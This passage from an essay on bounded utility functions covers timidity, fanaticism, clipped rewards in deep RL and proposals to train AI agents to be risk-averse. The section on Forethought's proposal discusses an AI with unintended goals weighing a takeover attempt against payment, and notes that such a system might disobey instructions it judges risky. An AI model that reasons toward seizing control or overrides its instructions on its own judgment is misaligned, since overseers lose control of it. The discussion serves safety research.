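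The smooth function doesn't have this problem. Adding wealth w multiplies every e^(−x/B) by the same factor, e^(−w/B), so it leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to be cautious about money and other resources, states that only agents of this type and risk-neutral agents have preferences that are independent of background risk. ("Background" here means a random amount that is statistically independent of the choice. Barrett's five-state table, where the background varied with the same states as the long shot, is not covered.)

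So no utility function bounded both above and below can have this independence. The smooth function has it because it leaves losses unbounded, but this means a tiny chance of a large loss can outweigh any gain. Suppose B is $100, and a plan will almost certainly bring an enormous gain but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,400. The gain can add at most 100 to expected utility, and the loss subtracts about 120, so the agent refuses, however large the gain. If it has $10,000 to lose, a 4 in 10^44 chance of losing everything is enough to make it refuse. Someone could therefore easily exploit this agent with implausible threats, though not with implausible promises.

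### Repeated chances

As the number of choices grows, an agent with a capped total becomes less willing to gamble, while an agent that trims its total winnings becomes more willing. Suppose an agent has a hard cap of two million on its final total, and must take either the rare-prize gamble every time or a sure 1 every time. For a single choice, the gamble is worth 2, so the agent takes it. For a million choices, gambling gives a 63% chance of at least one prize and is worth 1.26 million, which still beats the sure million. For two million choices, gambling is worth 1.73 million, so the agent takes the sure payoffs, which add up to the full two million.

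With the smooth function, the number of independent gambles makes no difference. An agent that would refuse each gamble alone would also refuse any number of them together.

Sprenger and Heesen consider agents with bounded, continuous and increasing utility functions who are offered the average payoff of n plays of a game. They prove that if the game has a weak expectation μ, the price each agent puts on the average approaches μ as n grows. The proof uses the guarantee above. For large n, the average is almost certain to be near μ, and the small remaining probability can shift expected utility by at most that probability times the range of the utility function.

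With the smooth function and B = 100, a single play of the rare-prize gamble is worth about 0.0001. The average of ten billion plays is worth about 999.5, close to the mean of 1,000. So an agent that seems far too cautious about one play values the average of very many plays almost as an expected-value maximiser would.

### The case for a bound

A bound on utility may be nearly unavoidable for an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers such an agent, whose utility depends on what it will perceive and is at least as large as some computable function with no upper bound. The paper proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded both above and below, expected utility is always undefined.

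The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink:

1. For each n, take the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. No computable function can keep up with this maximum, which overtakes every such function infinitely often.
2. For each of these record-setting programs, there is an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and delivers at least that much utility.
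3. The agent's probability for each such environment is at least some computable amount, so it can't shrink as fast as the utility grows.
4. Infinitely many terms in the sum of probability times utility are therefore at least 1, and the sum can't converge to a finite number.

This generalizes Yudkowsky's worry that a short description can name a vast number. The earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves a similar result for a simpler model, in which a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

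de Blanc mentions other ways out. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, care about something other than its own perceptions (an assumption he himself finds questionable), or have a utility function that no program can compute. He calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest approach. Even then, a best policy may not exist. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step is always better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends a theoretical agent of this kind, AIXI, to general utility functions, notes that some of them have no optimal policy.

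A planner whose simulator allows only finitely many outcomes doesn't face de Blanc's problem, so the case for bounding its utility depends more on whether its choices are sensible.

Sprenger and Heesen argue that a bound on utility is psychologically realistic, since there is no practical difference between owning 10^50 dollars and 10^100. A bound also gives every game a finite value. The St. Petersburg game is worth about $21 with a hard cap of a million dollars, and about $7 with the smooth function and B = 100. They suggest that most people would pay no more than $25. They accept that the price of a single play then depends on each person's utility function, and see no reason to call people irrational for disagreeing about it.

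A bounded utility function also handles infinite prizes, because it assigns them a finite utility near the bound. Beckstead and Thomas prove, from modest assumptions, that anyone who is fanatical about finite goods must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any guaranteed finite good.

### Timidity

The main objection to bounded utility is that it makes an agent refuse excellent trades. In the chain of 50,000 trades, each trade offers a life ten times longer at slightly worse odds. An agent with a hard cap of ten billion years accepts the first ten trades and stops with a 99% chance of ten billion years. That is a good place to stop, but the agent would still refuse the eleventh trade if it made the life a googolplex times longer.

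Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, in some cases, no increase in payoff can compensate for a slight cut in probability. They show that every theory must be timid, reckless (their word for fanatical) or non-transitive, meaning that it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. An agent that isn't timid will always accept a slight cut in probability for a large enough payoff. A chain of such trades takes it from a certainty to a minute chance, and by transitivity it must prefer the minute chance. Any transitive theory that isn't reckless must therefore reject some trade in the chain, so this isn't a special objection to bounded utility. Trimming is timid too, especially close to its threshold.

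Their further arguments are harder for a defender of bounds to dismiss. One concerns a machine that has a 10% chance of activating and saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify it so that, in 99% of the cases where it activates, it saves ten times as many people, and in the other 1% it saves one fewer. This looks like an obvious improvement, and so does repeating it with the same split of cases. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. An agent with a hard cap of 1,000 lives rejects the first modification, because it lowers expected utility from 100 to 99.999. An agent with a higher cap rejects a later one instead.

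Another of their examples uses a fair coin, so neither outcome has a small probability. The first gamble gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of ten billion happy years is already very close to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs a 10^70-fold increase in happy years. Tail discounting handles this case sensibly, because an even chance is far from the tail.

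A bound on utility can also make an agent favor long shots it would otherwise reject. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, utility is already near its upper limit and further benefits add almost nothing. If it was terrible, there is plenty of room for improvement. An agent with bounded utility may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people if the past was terrible to one that helps everyone alive if it was good, even though a good past is far more likely.

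The utopia example works because the agent counts the value of the whole world, including what it can't affect. The same objection applies to counting lives in distant galaxies. A designer can avoid this problem by capping only the difference that each choice makes. But an agent that applies the cap afresh to each choice can accept, one at a time, a series of gambles that it would refuse as a package, as in the two million choices above. Whether it matters what the agent counts depends on the planner's job. A delivery robot has no reason to count distant galaxies, but a planner that allocates a health budget has to decide whose existing welfare counts towards the cap.

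### Choices that are worse for everyone

Bounded utility can also conflict with the Pareto principle for prospects when a planner acts for many people. Under this principle, an option is better overall if it is at least as good in prospect for everyone and better for some. Kosonen shows that bounded theories violate the principle when combined with the view that an outcome's value is the sum of people's well-being. A planner that accepts both would sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for no one.

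Suppose a planner serves a million people and caps the value it assigns to their total well-being at one million. It can give everyone a well-being of 1 for certain, or toss a single coin that gives everyone 2.1 on heads and 0 on tails. The coin toss has an expected value of 1.05 for each person, so it is better for everyone if the well-being scale already accounts for their dislike of risk. But the cap reduces the total on heads from 2.1 million to one million, so the planner values the coin toss at 500,000 and the sure option at one million. It therefore chooses the option that is worse for everyone.

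The designer could cap each person's well-being separately and add up the results. For a fixed population, this satisfies the principle, at least by the capped measure of well-being. But the overall limit rises with the number of people, so a planner that can bring about more lives has no fixed limit, and fanaticism about the number of people returns. This seems a serious problem for anyone using a bound as a theory of what is good for the world, but it matters little for a planner that manages one owner's money.

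### Where to put the bound

Any particular bound looks arbitrary. In the rare-prize gamble, the planner's choice reverses when the cap rises from 900,000 to 1.1 million, but nothing about the prize suggests which cap is right.

A very high bound may not help much either, since Kosonen notes that an agent with one will still accept Satan's coin tosses or pay the mugger. To refuse Bostrom's mugger, Pascal needs a cap below 10^16 happy days. Eight billion people would live through that many days in about 3,400 years. A planner that counts happy days for all of humanity, with a cap low enough to refuse this mugger, would assign almost no value to the human future beyond that point.

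Trimming also requires an arbitrary choice, but the designer chooses a probability and can do so without deciding how good outcomes could get. Setting a cap means choosing an amount of value. A hard cap also needs a zero point, because adding a constant to the value of every outcome changes which outcomes the cap affects. Choosing a cap may be easier where value has a natural scale. For example, a factory owner probably has a rough idea of the profit beyond which more would make little difference.

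### Clipped rewards in deep reinforcement learning

Engineers have limited rewards for years, mostly to keep training stable. The best-known early case is DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games in 2013. Scores vary widely between games, so its developers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This let them use the same settings for every game, but it changed the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet is worth 10 points and eating a ghost is worth at least 200, but DQN received a reward of 1 for either.

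Clipping limits each reward rather than the total, so an agent trained with rewards clipped at 1 prefers two separate rewards of 1 to a single reward of 10^9. Its total is limited only because later rewards count for less. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 100. Such an agent would value the rare-prize gamble at one millionth and take the sure 1, but this choice is a side effect of clipping rewards to make the arithmetic manageable.

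Later systems often rescaled rewards instead, dividing them by a running estimate of their typical size. Dividing all rewards by the same number doesn't change which plan has the highest mean, so rescaling doesn't protect against fanaticism. Other systems compressed returns, for example by taking roughly a square root. A pure square root lowers the value of the rare-prize gamble to 0.03, but it is unbounded, so the agent would choose the gamble if the prize were above 10^12.

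### Proposals for risk-averse AI agents

Recent proposals would deliberately make AI agents cautious. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines what attitudes to risk should guide these agents, on the grounds that they act on the world directly, whereas chatbots mostly inform people who then act.

Forethought has a more specific purpose in mind. An AI system may turn out to have goals its developers didn't intend, and it might then try to seize control. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount and thought it had a 50% chance of success, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive. So the proposal is to train AI systems to have the smooth utility function

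u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. This ranks gambles in the same way as the smooth function above with B = 1/α.

With α = 0.01, even the whole universe has a utility of at most 1, so a 50% chance of getting it is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers the promise to that gamble if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which requires x to be about $394, or about ten cents a day over time. With α = 0.000001, the required payment is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a very capable system. But if α is too large, the system would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a likely $394.

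The scheme depends on payment being more likely than a successful takeover. A system that is almost sure it would win won't accept any offer.

Several objections to bounded utility are not persuasive here. Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is plainly timid, but the designers want timidity in this case. The system is also cautious only with its own resources. Its employer can structure its pay to reward risk-neutral decisions about the employer's money, as hedge funds do with their traders.

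The lack of a lower bound on utility is more troublesome. Forethought concedes that such a system might disobey an instruction that slightly raised the risk of what it considers a catastrophe, even if the instruction would almost certainly do great good. Paying the system helps, because it could spend the money on making the catastrophe less severe. If it is 90% sure that it could do this, it will accept instructions that multiply the risk by about 10. It would have to be 99.9% sure to accept a factor of 1,000. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this utility function with the goal of maximising welfare.

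Developers can't write a utility function directly into a language model, so they have to train the model to be risk-averse and hope that this carries over to much larger stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomical ones. The share of safe, cooperative choices rose from 2% to about 70% with the best methods. They conclude that this is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

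In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a written character that included statements such as "I am risk-averse" and the utility formula. They then trained each model to act as if it were always given that description. On rephrased versions of the test, their best Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the test's own format. On Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test how cautious it was. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over later ones.

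One of their test questions shows how steep the utility function is for losses. The model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of losing $70,000 | Otherwise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 14% | Gain $28,000 | $14,280 |
| Riskier | 22% | Gain $890,000 | $678,800 |

The intended answer is the safer gamble. With α = 0.01, a loss of $70,000 has a utility of about −10^304, so only the chances of the loss matter, however large the gains are. This may be fine as a stand-in for choosing between cooperation and rebellion, but an investor would not want a planner to reason this way about their money.

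### Combining a bound with a robust estimator

A bounded utility function defines the planner's objective, while a robust estimator is a method for measuring that objective from a limited number of rollouts. A planner can use both by converting each return into utility and then applying the estimator to the utilities.

A robust estimator improves the planner's choices if the designer sets the utility bound low enough that rare outcomes don't account for most of the value. Otherwise it makes them worse. Suppose the planner runs 10,000 rollouts of the rare-prize gamble with a cap of 10^5, and the prize appears once. The gamble's expected utility is 0.1, so the planner should choose the sure 1. But the sample mean of the capped returns is 10, so a planner that uses it takes the gamble. With 1,000 such gambles to choose from, it would almost certainly find one that looks this good. The median-of-means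 is 0, so a planner that uses it correctly chooses the sure 1. With a cap of 10^7, the gamble's expected utility is 10 and the planner should take it, but the median-of-means is still 0, so the planner wrongly turns it down.

The bound in turn limits the estimator's bias. If utilities lie between 0 and B, a trimmed mean that discards the k highest and k lowest of n returns can fall below the sample mean by at most kB/n. With 10,000 returns, six discarded from each end, and a cap of 1,000, this limit is 0.6. With a cap of 10^5, the limit is 60, and the planner would need about a million rollouts, still discarding six from each end, to bring it back to 0.6.

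Bounded utility and trimming also both protect against faulty simulators. In the earlier example of a bug that raised a plan's estimate from 50 to about 300,050, a cap of 100 reduces the error to about 0.015, so trimming is unnecessary. A cap of 10^6 leaves an error of about 300, but trimming a few returns from each end removes nearly all of it.

The planner should still trim a smaller share of rollouts as their number grows. If the share were fixed, the planner would be maximising a trimmed mean of utility and would again be open to the money pump.
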